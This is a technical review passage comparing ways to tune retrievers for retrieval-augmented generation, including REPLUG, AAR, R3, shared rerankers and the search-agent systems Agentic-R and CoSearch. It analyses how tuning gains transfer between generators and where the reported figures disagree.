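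Other work from 2026 supports the less disputed half of the Capital One result, that a retriever should be tuned. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested a system that retrieves from a network of linked facts. The system ranked a correct answer first for 77.0% of questions with a retriever trained on automatically generated labels, 72.5% with no retriever and 68.4% with a frozen one, so the frozen retriever was worse than none. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for History-Aware Dense Retriever in RAG* (2026) describes a wider shift towards tuning only the retriever, partly to save resources and partly because a retriever trained on its own is easier to deploy in different systems.

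## REPLUG, AAR and R3: a retriever tuned to one model and used with another

A retriever tuned on one generator's feedback may work well only with that generator. REPLUG, AAR and R3 each tune a retriever on feedback from a frozen generator, then pair it with other generators. They therefore test how much tuning a retriever to a generator helps without joint training, and how much of that benefit transfers.

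If utility were entirely specific to each model, transfer should fail, and every new generator would need its own retriever. A developer could instead tune the retriever just once, using whichever model is cheapest to run, if utility were entirely shared. In *LLM-Specific Utility*, models did worse with each other's useful passages than with their own, though empty passage sets and chance may explain part of the loss. A trained retriever is a fairer test because it learns from thousands of questions, so chance effects on individual labels should mostly cancel out.

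### REPLUG: feedback from GPT-3 Curie

*REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) adds retrieval to models that outsiders can reach only through an API. It combines the generator's predictions from different passages much as RAG-Token does. The retriever is Contriever, either untuned or tuned with feedback from GPT-3 Curie, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

The tuning needs no questions because each training example is a stretch of text split in two, with the first half as the query and the second half as the right answer. Shi and colleagues took 800,000 of these stretches, each 256 tokens long, from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, academic papers and other text. The retriever fetches 20 passages for each query, and Curie computes how likely the second half is given each passage. The retriever then learns to match these likelihoods through the loss that RA-DIT later used,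 which is closely related to Atlas's perplexity distillation.

The published formula probably differs slightly from what the team ran. It divides the probability of the whole continuation by a temperature of 0.1 before taking the exponential. The probability of 128 particular tokens in a row is practically zero whichever passage is prepended, so every passage would get almost the same target. Elsewhere the paper describes the signal in terms of perplexity, which suggests that the team averaged the score per token.

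REPLUG tested the retriever on eight models by measuring how well each predicted text from the Pile, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Generator | No retrieval | Untuned Contriever | Contriever tuned to Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
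| GPT-3 Babbage | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Tuning lowered the figure by 0.03 for Curie and by 0.02 to 0.06 for the other seven, so Curie gained no more than models whose feedback was not used in tuning. This is good evidence of shared utility, but it is limited because all eight models come from the same developer and the test text comes from the same collection as the training text. A retriever that has learned what kinds of passages go together in the Pile should help any model predict text from it.

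The gains from tuning were much smaller on question answering. Codex, an OpenAI model (175 billion parameters, according to the paper), scored 68.3% on the MMLU exam questions without retrieval, 71.4% with the untuned retriever and 71.8% with the tuned one. On Natural Questions the scores were 40.6%, 44.7% and 45.5%, and on TriviaQA they were 73.6%, 76.8% and 77.3%. The 5.1% improvement on MMLU reported in the abstract is a relative gain over Codex without retrieval. It corresponds to 3.5 percentage points, of which tuning contributed only 0.4. Shi and colleagues did not tune a retriever to Codex, so it is hard to tell whether the fit to Curie transferred poorly or whether tuning on continuations of random text does not prepare a retriever well for question answering.

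### AAR: the passages a small model attends to

If the same documents help different models, the model that gives the feedback can be small. In *Augmentation-Adapted Retriever Improves Generalization of Language Models as Generic Plug-In*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tuned a retriever, AAR, with feedback from Flan-T5 Base (250 million parameters). They then used it with larger Flan-T5 models and InstructGPT (175 billion).

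Flan-T5 reads ten passages through Fusion-in-Decoder, as Atlas's generator does. Yu and colleagues score passage $i$ by the attention it receives when the decoder produces its first token:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{L\,H\,T_i}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} a_{l,h,t}.$$

Here $a_{l,h,t}$ is the attention weight on token $t$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The model has $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, and the passage and question together have $T_i$ tokens. The two highest-scoring passages become positives, along with any that human annotators chose. The negatives come from the retriever's own top 100. Training uses a contrastive loss on MS MARCO questions, so neither test set, MMLU or PopQA, appears in training.

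With the better of two AAR retrievers, InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.2% on MMLU and from 34.7% to 52.0% on PopQA. These gains are again over no retrieval, and most of the 17-point gain on PopQA probably comes from access to Wikipedia. With the same retriever, Flan-T5 Base reached 37.7% on PopQA using Wikipedia but only 13.6% using the MS MARCO passages. Yu and colleagues also report that AAR beat the same retrievers without this tuning. The gain was larger for ANCE, which had trained only on MS MARCO, than for Contriever, which had trained more extensively.

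Two of their results more directly favour the idea that different models find the same documents useful. Labels from Flan-T5 Large were no better than labels from Flan-T5 Base, even for large generators. Taking the labels from the model that would use the retriever did not significantly raise that model's MMLU accuracy, although it could triple the training cost.

Yu and colleagues explain this by comparing the positive sets. They measure overlap as the number of passages two sets share divided by the number in either. Sets from different Flan-T5 models overlapped by more than 55%, while sets from models and human annotators overlapped by about 13%. Two random pairs of passages from the same ten would overlap by 11% to 14%, depending on how one averages, so the overlap between models is well above chance. A random pair would overlap by up to 10% with a single human-labelled passage, so the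 overlap between Flan-T5's attention and the annotators' labels is little more than chance.

That could mean that models need different passages than people do, as Yu and colleagues argue, or that attention is a poor guide to which passages helped. They acknowledge that a model may attend to readable passages rather than informative ones, and in *LLM-Specific Utility*, ranking passages by attention did worse than keeping the retriever's original order. The models in the overlap test also share a design and much of their training, so their agreement is weak evidence about models from different developers.

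### A later test of both methods

*Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) supplies the comparison with untuned retrievers on newer generators. It tested AAR and REPLUG retrievers on ten tasks, including question answering, fact-checking and conversation. These are averages over the ten tasks, whose scores mix accuracy with measures of word overlap:

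| Retriever | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 29.6 |
| Contriever, untuned | 36.1 | 30.7 |
| Contriever, tuned by AAR | 37.0 | 31.0 |
| Contriever, tuned by REPLUG | 37.6 | 31.9 |
| BGE-base, untuned | 40.5 | 35.3 |

Tuning Contriever added between 0.3 and 1.5 points, while replacing it with BGE, a stronger ready-made retriever, added more than 4. A developer starting from an old retriever would therefore have gained more by switching to a newer one than by using either kind of feedback. The table does not rule out that feedback would also improve the newer retriever, and R3 tests something closer to that possibility.

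### R3: labels that follow the retriever

Jiawei Zhou and Lei Chen describe R3 in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning*. R3 differs from AAR mainly in that it judges a passage by its effect on the answer and keeps labelling new passages as the retriever changes.

R3 first retrieves passages with the current parameters. Its retriever, SiDR, turns a text into 30,522 numbers, one for each token in its vocabulary. SiDR can compare a query's numbers either with a passage's own numbers or with a record of which tokens the passage contains. The record stays the same when training changes the parameters. R3 searches these records for 20 candidates, then encodes the candidates with the current parameters to rank them.

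Next, R3 labels these passages by whether they helped. Generating an answer with each one during training would be slow, so Zhou and Chen generate answers beforehand. For each question, they retrieve 100 passages, have Llama3-8B answer with one passage at a time, check the answers, and record the probability it assigned to the right answer with each passage. During training, a new passage counts as positive if it makes the right answer more likely than every passage that led to a wrong answer did, and as negative if it makes the right answer less likely than every passage that led to a right one did.

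Suppose the right answer had likelihoods of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 with the successful passages, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.02 with the failed ones. A new passage with a likelihood of 0.6 is positive because it exceeds 0.4, the highest likelihood among the failed passages. One with 0.2 is negative because it is below 0.3, the lowest among the successful ones. R3 discards a passage with 0.35, since a passage with a lower likelihood succeeded and one with a higher likelihood failed. For true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, a passage is positive if the right option is more likely than every other option.

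The last step is contrastive training, much like DPR's. The positive is chosen at random from the passages that succeeded, and the negative is the highest-ranked passage that failed. The first half of training is a warm-up that uses only the passages labelled beforehand, and the second half uses newly retrieved ones. Zhou and Chen call the method reinforcement learning because the retriever learns from the outcomes of its own searches. When they replaced the contrastive loss with one that matches likelihoods, as REPLUG's does, the gains levelled off sooner. They suspect that a small retriever can learn to tell helpful passages from unhelpful ones but cannot reproduce a large model's exact preferences.

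The whole procedure takes less than a day on four GPUs for each dataset. Besides three familiar question sets, Zhou and Chen used PubHealth, which contains health claims to be judged true or false, and ARC-Challenge, which contains multiple-choice science questions from school exams. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The table shows accuracy with one passage in the prompt. The last three columns show the change in accuracy when other generators use the retriever tuned to Llama3-8B.

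| Dataset | Llama3-8B, original retriever | Llama3-8B, R3 | Change | Llama3-Instruct-8B | Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.2 | 47.8 | +5.6 | +3.6 | +2.5 | +2.2 |
| TriviaQA | 62.0 | 65.8 | +3.8 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| HotpotQA | 39.1 | 47.1 | +8.0 | +1.7 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| PubHealth | 63.5 | 69.5 | +6.0 | −2.0 | −2.9 | −3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9 | 59.2 | +2.3 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

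R3 improved every score for the generator that gave the feedback, without changing that generator. Feedback from a frozen generator can therefore make a retriever considerably more useful, at least for that generator. This experiment does not test whether joint training would have improved the scores further.

### The figures for Natural Questions

On Natural Questions, the paper's main table lists Llama3-Instruct's starting score as 47.2% in one place and 45.2% in another. With R3 it scored 48.8%, so the transferred gain is either 1.6 or 3.6 points.

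A second discrepancy affects the report's main concern more. For this dataset, SiDR had already trained on labelled Natural Questions passages before R3 began, so the gain of 5.6 points would be over a retriever tuned on relevance labels, a much harder baseline than an off-the-shelf one. But an appendix gives 42.7% before R3 and 44.1% after for what appears to be the same retriever, a gain of only 1.4 points. *OpenRAG* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the same two figures.

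The appendix also reports results for a version of SiDR that was never trained on Natural Questions. It starts at 34.4% and rises to 39.8% with generator feedback alone, or 42.7% with relevance labels alone. So where good labels existed, they helped more than generator feedback. Adding feedback to the labels helped further, though the size of that gain depends on which table is right.

*OpenRAG* used this version for its transfer test. Feedback raised Llama3-8B's score by 5.4 points, and the other three generators gained about half as much with the same retriever (2.4, 2.8 and 3.0 points). This is probably the better estimate for Natural Questions, because the starting scores in that paper are consistent with each other.

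### How much of the gain carries over

Zhou and Chen conclude that what R3 learns transfers between models on question answering but not on other tasks. The claim about question answering is a little generous. On TriviaQA, the other generators kept between a tenth and two-fifths of the gain. On HotpotQA, where Llama3-8B gained most, two of them kept about a fifth and Mistral got slightly worse. These results fit neither extreme account of utility, because some of the gain transfers, but usually less than half.

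The missing part may arise because Llama3-8B is a base model, rather than because the models need different information. The other three have been trained to follow instructions. Base models make some simple mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, Llama3-8B answers a question by copying the passage's title. A retriever could raise such a model's score by favouring passages whose titles happen to be the answer, but this would do little for a generator that reads the passage properly. Tuning the retriever to an instruction-trained model and then using it with the base model would show whether transfer is better in that direction.

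### Specialisation during training

PubHealth is the only dataset on which every other generator did worse with the tuned retriever. With ten passages in the prompt, Llama3-Instruct lost 5.7 points. Zhou and Chen tracked the scores during the second half of training. The column of scores from before the warm-up comes from their main results.

| Generator | Original retriever | After warm-up | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
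|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, which gives the feedback | 63.5 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama3-Instruct-8B | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 50.1 | 49.8 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 47.7 | 46.7 |

Zhou and Chen describe transfer as improving at first and then declining as the retriever specialises. The decline is clear, but the early improvement mostly disappears when compared with the original retriever. At their best, Mistral was 0.3 points above its starting score and Llama3-Instruct was 0.1 below. By then Llama3-8B had gained 4.2 points. The other models therefore shared hardly any of the improvement on PubHealth, and the later part of training harmed them. Stopping a quarter of the way through would have lowered Llama3-8B's final score by 1.8 points but avoided nearly all of the other models' losses.

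*OpenRAG* attributes the specialisation to the form of the answers. When the answer is a single token, the label depends only on what one model will write next, and the retriever can learn to influence that prediction. This may have little to do with evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is "Study: Vaccine for Breast, Ovarian Cancer Has Potential", and the passage is about a researcher who tested vaccines for prostate cancer and melanoma. Given this passage, Llama assigns "true" a probability of 0.116 and "false" 0.109. The right answer is "true", so the passage counts as a success. Another model could easily assign "false" the higher probability given the same passage.

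Results for ready-made retrievers also suggest that Llama's verdicts on PubHealth change easily with the retrieved passage. Zhou and Chen tried ten retrievers, and none got Llama3-8B above 65% accuracy. Yet for 92% of the claims, at least one of the ten supplied a passage that led to the right verdict. Some of those passages were surely better evidence. But there are only two possible verdicts, so a model whose verdict changes easily between passages will be right with at least one of them almost every time. Training a retriever on such outcomes partly teaches it which passages change this particular model's verdict.

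ARC-Challenge also has single-token answers and shows almost no damage. Its training set has only a few hundred questions, so the retriever may not have moved far enough from its starting point. During training, R3 had to score about 14 new passages per question on ARC-Challenge and 128 on PubHealth, which suggests that the PubHealth retriever moved much further.

A stricter labelling rule might prevent some of this. R3 could require a clear margin between the right option and the others, or use only labels on which several models agree. Neither paper tries this, although it would show whether the specialised part of the gain comes from real differences in what helps each model or from labels decided by narrow margins.

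### Passages that help without supporting the answer

R3 improved answers on TriviaQA but worsened retrieval by the usual standard. The share of questions whose top passage contained a reference answer fell from 56.1% to 53.9%, but Llama's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 65.8%. The share of all questions that Llama answered correctly from a passage without a reference answer must therefore have been at least 5.9% before tuning and at least 11.9% after it.

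Zhou and Chen take this as a sign that whether a passage contains the answer is a poor measure of its usefulness, and one of their examples supports them. The question is when *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* was made, and 1978 is an accepted answer. The retrieved passage lists the awards the radio series won and mentions 1978 only as the year of an award. It counts as containing the answer, although nobody could learn the answer from it. A retriever that stopped returning such passages would be better, but it would score lower on the usual measure.

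Another example suggests a less welcome explanation, that some passages may help only by prompting the model to recall an answer learned in training. Llama is asked who sang "Buddy, Can You Spare a Dime?" and given a passage about the song's writers, its melody and the attempts to ban it from the radio. The passage doesn't name a singer, but Llama correctly answers Bing Crosby, evidently from memory. A training signal based on the likelihood of the right answer rewards such passages too, because it rewards any passage that raises that likelihood.

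As a partial safeguard, R3 drops a question if all 100 passages lead to the right answer or if none does. But it never compares Llama's answer with a passage to its answer without one. If Llama can name the song's singer without a passage, but a few distracting passages make it name somebody else, the question stays in the training set, and every passage that doesn't disrupt the correct answer can count as a success. The retriever may then learn to avoid distractors, which is useful but different from learning to find evidence.

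AAR shows a similar pattern. Yu and colleagues deleted the exact answers from the retrieved passages and asked the questions again. Accuracy fell less with a retriever trained on the model's preferred passages than with one trained on human choices. Before the deletion, only 0.6% of the model's preferred passages contained the exact answer, compared with 13.0% of the human ones. When the question was what happens if you miss your cruise ship, annotators chose a passage on whom to speak to at the port, while the model preferred one explaining that the cruise line will not pay for the journey to the next port. Yu and colleagues describe this as help from another perspective, which seems fair here. In other cases, the deletion may have mattered little because the model was not using the passage for its answer.

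*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) found a similar problem when it used likelihood to detect answers that the retrieved text does not support. The scores became less informative, and sometimes misleading, when the top passage lacked the decisive fact, because models filled the gap with a plausible answer from memory and assigned it a high likelihood.

A passage that only helps the generator recall an answer is as good as one that contains it if correctness is all that matters, but not if users want to check the answer against the passage. A retriever that has learned to select such passages is also a risk when facts change. It will do well on questions from the period when the generator was trained, but the system may later give outdated answers, such as the name of a former president. Neither the AAR nor the R3 experiments include Lewis and colleagues' test of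 swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia, which would expose this problem.

Labeling passages by whether they support the answer is the obvious remedy, but it has so far worked less well than hoped. In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026), judges separated passages with partial or insufficient evidence from passages with none, but using these distinctions to choose hard negatives did not reliably improve the retriever.

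### One retriever for many generators

Someone who expects to serve several generators can collect feedback from all of them. *Towards a Search Engine for Machines* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) built 18 RAG systems from small versions of T5 and BART, each fine-tuned on one of six datasets. BM25 found 100 passages for each query, and a reranker ranked them. The reranker was trained to recognise passages that led to good answers, based on how well each system answered when given a single passage.

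The average score across the 18 systems was 55.4 with BM25 alone and 59.9 when each system had its own reranker. It rose to 60.4 when the three systems for each dataset shared a reranker, and to 60.9 when all 18 shared one. Identifying the system and task to the shared reranker made no significant difference.

This favours shared utility, but the common reranker also had more training data, because it learned from the feedback of all 18 systems while each individual reranker learned from only one. The extra data may have outweighed a real loss of fit to each system. Testing this would require a comparison with equal amounts of feedback. The recommendation holds either way, because in practice the developer gets the extra data. A follow-up, *Learning to Rank for Multiple Retrieval-Augmented Models through Iterative Utility Maximization* (2024), repeats the exchange in rounds, so that systems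 also judge the passages that the improved model finds.

The shared reranker also helped three generators whose feedback had not been used to train it. On Natural Questions, PEGASUS rose from 33.4% with BM25 to 45.3%, Mistral-7B from 15.2% to 21.3% and Llama 2 from 11.1% to 16.6%. The reranker transferred less well to new tasks than to new models, and brought no significant improvement on long answers or on linking names to Wikipedia entries, even for generators whose feedback it had been trained on.

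Fact-checking was again the exception. On FEVER, all three systems scored 0.6 to 3.2 points lower with a reranker trained on their own feedback than with plain BM25. Answers in both FEVER and PubHealth are limited to a few fixed verdicts, so a passage can lead a model to the right verdict without being good evidence, which may explain both exceptions.

### Changing generators, and generators behind an API

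These results support tuning the retriever once and keeping it when a system answers factual questions and its generator changes often. Relevance labels are the safest basis for tuning because they do not depend on any generator, and on Natural Questions they improved results more than generator feedback did. Feedback from several generators is a reasonable substitute. For true-or-false verdicts, a new generator can perform worse with a retriever tuned to the old one than with the untuned retriever, so it makes sense to keep the original retriever and its index. Tuning only the query encoder would make this easier, since every version could search the same stored passage vectors.

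When a generator is available only through an API, there are fewer kinds of feedback for training the retriever. None of the three methods sends gradients through the generator, but REPLUG and R3 both need the probability it gives to a particular answer. REPLUG could get this from the GPT-3 API, but not every provider returns such probabilities. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) argues that providers should publish them so users can adapt closed models. AAR needs attention weights, which is one reason to take them from a small open model. Its results with InstructGPT suggest that such a stand-in can work for factual questions. The PubHealth results are a reason not to rely on one for verdicts, since even Llama3-8B was a poor stand-in for its own instruction-trained version.

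If the API returns only text, the developer can still label passages by checking whether the answer is right. Salemi and Zamani's systems return only a score for the answer. R3's warm-up labels also come from checking written answers, and on PubHealth the warm-up accounted for 2.2 of the 6.0 points that Llama3-8B gained. But labelling 100 passages for each of the roughly 87,000 training questions in Salemi and Zamani's version of Natural Questions would take nearly nine million API calls.

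Another option is to ask the model to judge relevance directly. In *ARL2*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT label whether a paragraph fully supports, partly supports or does not support an answer to the question. Given a paragraph about a song's lyrics and the question of who wrote the song, ChatGPT chose "no support" because the paragraph never names the writer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prefer these labels to likelihood partly because likelihood gives the retriever little information when the model can already answer without the paragraph. To reduce calls to ChatGPT, they use the retriever to label the kinds of questions on which it is already confident. *Syntriever* (2025) asks the model only which of two highly ranked passages is more relevant to the question.

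Such judgements avoid rewarding mere reminders. But they bring the training target back towards relevance, since any capable model should produce much the same judgement of whether a paragraph answers a question. The retriever should then transfer well to other generators but learn little about what a particular one needs.

Before switching to a new generator, a developer can test it with both the tuned and the original retriever on questions with known answers. This comparison needs a large sample. If the two retrievers lead to different results on 15% of the questions, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points even with 1,000 questions. A test of that size would usually detect a loss as large as Mistral's on PubHealth, but not a loss of one point.

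## Agentic-R and CoSearch: joint training when the model writes its own searches

Most of the systems described so far search once, using the user's question as the query. A search agent is a language model that writes its own query, reads the passages that come back, and decides whether to search again or answer. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a poor first search leads the agent to a wrong answer. The question was who founded the honky-tonk (a country-music bar) at the centre of John Travolta's third major acting role. With an off-the-shelf retriever, the agent's first search returned a general biography of Travolta. The agent guessed that the film was *Get Shorty*, searched for a honky-tonk in it and named the wrong man. With a retriever trained for agents, the same first query returned a passage on *Urban Cowboy* and Gilley's Club, and a second search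 found the founder, Mickey Gilley.

Searching in several steps makes a retriever harder to train. The agent's queries change as it learns, and they have no reference answers. A passage's effect may show only after further searches. A capable agent can also make up for a weak retriever by rephrasing its queries, so a better retriever may reduce the number of searches without improving the answers much.

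Rephrasing has limits, though. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of finding papers that could inspire new research, the retriever's top 100 results contained 70% of the target papers, and agents found almost none of the rest. Training does not reliably improve queries either. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the queries of agents trained in four ways with those an untrained model wrote from the same search history. In three of the four cases, the trained agent's queries found fewer of the supporting passages.

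The usual training method follows Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues, 2025). The agent earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, while the retriever stays frozen. *BRIDGE* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an attempt fails because the retriever missed a passage, training discourages the agent's reasoning and queries, even if they were sensible. Freezing the retriever is still common. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) describes the retrieval step as generally fixed in existing methods, and *CO-GRAFT* (November 2026) uses Search-R1's set-up with E5, a ready-made dense retriever.

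### How Agentic-R scores a passage

For each query the agent writes, Liu and colleagues retrieve 20 passages and score them in two ways. The first, local relevance, is how well a passage answers the current query. The query has no reference answer, so a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, infers one where it can from the agent's full search history and the final reference answer. It then grades all 20 passages from 0 to 100. The second, answer correctness, is whether the agent reaches the right final answer when it continues from a given passage, possibly after more searches.

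Passages that lead to the right answer rank above those that do not, and relevance breaks ties. The top passage becomes the positive for contrastive training if it led to the right answer and scored at least 60 for relevance. If no passage meets both conditions, the query is dropped. Suppose passages A and B both lead to the right answer and score 85 and 30 for relevance, while C scores 90 but leads to a wrong answer. A is the positive, and C ranks last despite being the most relevant. R3, by contrast, could reward a passage that merely prompted the model to recall an answer.

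Answer correctness is a noisy signal of a passage's usefulness. The agent may recover from a useless passage by searching again, or make an unrelated mistake after reading a good one. The comparison is fair, as Liu and colleagues argue, because all 20 passages follow the same search history, but chance can still decide individual labels. The 15 negatives come from the 19 lower-ranked passages, so they can include passages like B that led to the right answer.

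The relevance grades account for more than half of the first round's gain. Average exact match over seven question sets was 39.6% with untuned E5, 41.1% with a retriever trained on relevance alone, 40.6% with one trained on answer correctness alone, and 42.3% with one trained on both.

The retriever also takes the user's original question as input, and removing it lowered performance by 0.7 points. Adding the agent's earlier queries made the results worse, probably because each new query already makes sense by itself. *AgentIR* (2026) focuses on another source of context, the reasoning the agent writes before a query, which conventional retrievers don't receive.

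### Training the agent and the retriever in turns

Agentic-R trains the agent and the retriever in turns. The agent first learns by reinforcement learning with E5 frozen, and the retriever then trains on the agent's queries. A second round repeats both steps with the improved models. This is closer to the extra rounds that Lin and colleagues tried with RA-DIT than to strict joint training, which updates both models at once. Agentic-R requires a new index at most once per round.

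Liu and colleagues tested the retrievers with their own agent and with two agents from other teams, R1-Searcher and SimpleDeepSearcher. They also trained a REPLUG retriever on the users' questions from the same datasets. These are average exact-match scores over the seven sets:

| Search agent | Untuned E5 | REPLUG | Agentic-R, round one | Agentic-R, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own agent, round one | 39.6 | 39.2 | 42.3 | Not tested |
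| Own agent, round two | 41.7 | 41.8 | 44.1 | 45.0 |
| R1-Searcher | 41.7 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 43.6 |
| SimpleDeepSearcher | 37.2 | 37.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 |

Replacing E5 with the first-round retriever adds 2.6 points for the first agent and 2.4 for the second. The second agent is about 2 points better than the first with either retriever. The two gains roughly add up, which suggests that the second agent did not adapt specifically to the retriever it trained with. If it had, its advantage should have been larger with that retriever than with E5.

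Liu and colleagues conclude that a better retriever improves the agent's training. The second agent scored higher even with E5, which fits this explanation, but the gain could also come from chance, or from extra training if the second agent continued from the first. Training a second agent with E5 for equally long would have distinguished between these explanations.

The second round of retriever training added less than the first, and its average gains are unreliable because one of the seven sets, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions but counts as much as the others. With R1-Searcher, eight more right answers on Bamboogle account for about 0.9 points of the 1.15-point average gain. On the other six sets, the second round added an average of about 0.5 points with both Agentic-R's own agent and SimpleDeepSearcher, and about 0.3 with R1-Searcher.

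Most of the retriever's benefit transfers to agents it was never trained with. The final version adds 3.3 points over E5 with its own agent, and 2.0 and 2.3 points with two others. Since those two agents never adapted to this retriever, the main cause of the gains must be that it handles agent-written queries better. R3's gains on question answering usually transferred less well.

REPLUG's average was close to E5's or below it, which suggests that training a retriever with feedback on users' questions prepares it poorly for agents' queries. But Agentic-R also had the large model's relevance grades and the original question as input, so the type of query may not explain the whole difference between Agentic-R and REPLUG.

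### What an ideal ranking could add

*CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) first estimated how much an agent loses through imperfect retrieval. At each search, E5 fetched 50 passages and the agent normally read the top five. In the ideal version, the researchers moved every passage containing the final reference answer to the top. This raised average F1 over the seven question sets from 0.546 to 0.626 for an agent with 7 billion parameters (a relative gain of 14.7%), and from 0.440 to 0.558 for one with 3 billion (26.8%).

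These figures could be too low, because the test only reorders the 50 passages that E5 found and leaves out any useful passages beyond them. It also promotes a passage needed for an intermediate step only if that passage contains the final answer. On 2WikiQA, the trained CoSearch system even scored slightly higher than the ideal ranking (0.587 against 0.584).

They could also be too high, because the ideal ranking uses the answer key. If a question asks for a year and all the promoted passages mention the same year, the agent gets a strong hint even if none of them explains the answer. The utility labels in *LLM-Specific Utility* had a similar advantage.

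### Training the agent and a ranker at once

CoSearch trains an agent and a ranker in the same run. The ranker is a 7-billion-parameter language model that reads the user's question, the agent's query and E5's 50 passages, then writes out some reasoning and lists the best five. E5 stays frozen, and the ranker cannot recover a passage that E5 left out of the 50. CoSearch is therefore evidence about joint training of an agent and a ranker, and only indirectly about joint training of a retriever.

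Both models learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same prompt. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

This works easily for the agent, which makes eight attempts at each question, but the ranker's prompts differ between attempts because the agent writes different queries. Trying eight rankings for every query would take far too much computation, since each ranking changes what the agent reads and searches for next. With three searches, the eight attempts would grow to $8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$.

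Zeng and colleagues instead group similar queries from the eight existing attempts and compare rankings within each group. Queries count as similar if their word-overlap F1 score is at least 0.8. For example, "Host nation of 2004 Summer Olympics" and "host nation of the 2004 Summer Olympics" score 0.92. The rule is rough, since one group in the paper contains queries about the operators of Northern Cyprus's embassies in Istanbul and in Samsun, which presumably need different passages. Even so, removing the grouping lowered the 7B agent's average F1 from 0.568 to 0.549, the largest drop from any single change that did not make training fail.

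### Sharing the reward between agent and ranker

The agent's reward is the F1 score of its final answer, $r_{\text{ans}}$. The ranker also earns a relevance reward, $r_{\text{rel}}$, the average of three scores that are each 1 or 0, depending on whether a passage containing the reference answer is in its top one, top three and top five. Leaving aside a penalty for badly formatted output, the ranker's total reward is

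$$r_{\text{rank}} =
\begin{cases}
r_{\text{rel}} & \text{if E5 found such a passage and } r_{\text{rel}} \le 0.5,\\
r_{\text{rel}} + r_{\text{ans}} & \text{if E5 found such a passage and } r_{\text{rel}} > 0.5,\\
r_{\text{ans}} & \text{if E5 found none.}
\end{cases}$$

The relevance reward exceeds 0.5 only when a passage containing the answer is in the top three. If the first such passage is in fourth place, the ranker gets 1/3 however well the agent answers, so a lucky guess doesn't increase its reward. But a lucky guess can be rewarded when none of the 50 passages contains the answer. One example in the paper asks whether two films come from the same country. No passage counted as containing the answer, "yes", but an agent could easily guess it, and a correct guess would reward every ranking in that attempt.

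Without the agent's reward, average F1 fell from 0.568 to 0.560. Without the relevance reward, it fell to 0.552, not much above the 0.546 of a system with no ranker. A reward based only on the final answer therefore trains the ranker poorly, perhaps because every ranking in an attempt gets the same credit whether it helped or not.

Crediting individual searches does not always work better than rewarding only the final answer. Zhao and colleagues trained an agent with a frozen retriever, comparing final-answer reward with three methods that also credit individual steps. Final-answer reward did best in three of five settings. One of the other methods rewards a search for making the right answer more likely, which is close to a measure of utility. With Qwen3-8B, this method scored 49.1%, almost level with the 49.5% from final-answer reward, but with the base model Qwen2.5-7B it scored 29.7%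 against 45.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a base model's likelihoods are too unreliable to guide training. Training a retriever on likelihoods from a weak agent could run into the same problem.

### Does CoSearch's gain come from joint training?

Zeng and colleagues compared CoSearch with an agent that had no ranker and with one whose ranker stayed frozen while the agent trained. These are average F1 scores:

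| System | 7B agent | 3B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No ranker | 0.546 | 0.440 |
| Frozen ranker | 0.553 | 0.460 |
| Jointly trained ranker | 0.568 | 0.471 |
| Ideal ranking | 0.626 | 0.558 |

Joint training closes a little over a quarter of the gap between using no ranker and using the ideal ranking. It beats the frozen ranker by a smaller margin, 0.015 with the larger agent and 0.011 with the smaller one.

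Even this lead may not come from joint updating. The frozen ranker had trained on about 92,000 standalone queries from MS MARCO and Natural Questions, while CoSearch's ranker trained on the agent's own queries, many of them steps in longer searches. In the version without the agent's reward, the ranker trains on the agent's queries but learns only from relevance. This version scores 0.560, about halfway between the frozen ranker and full CoSearch. So roughly half of the lead seems to come from more suitable training queries and half from final-answer feedback, although differences this small could be chance.

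A developer could get both without joint training by collecting a trained agent's queries and training the ranker on them while the agent stays frozen. Zeng and colleagues did not test this, so their results show that joint training works but not that it is necessary.

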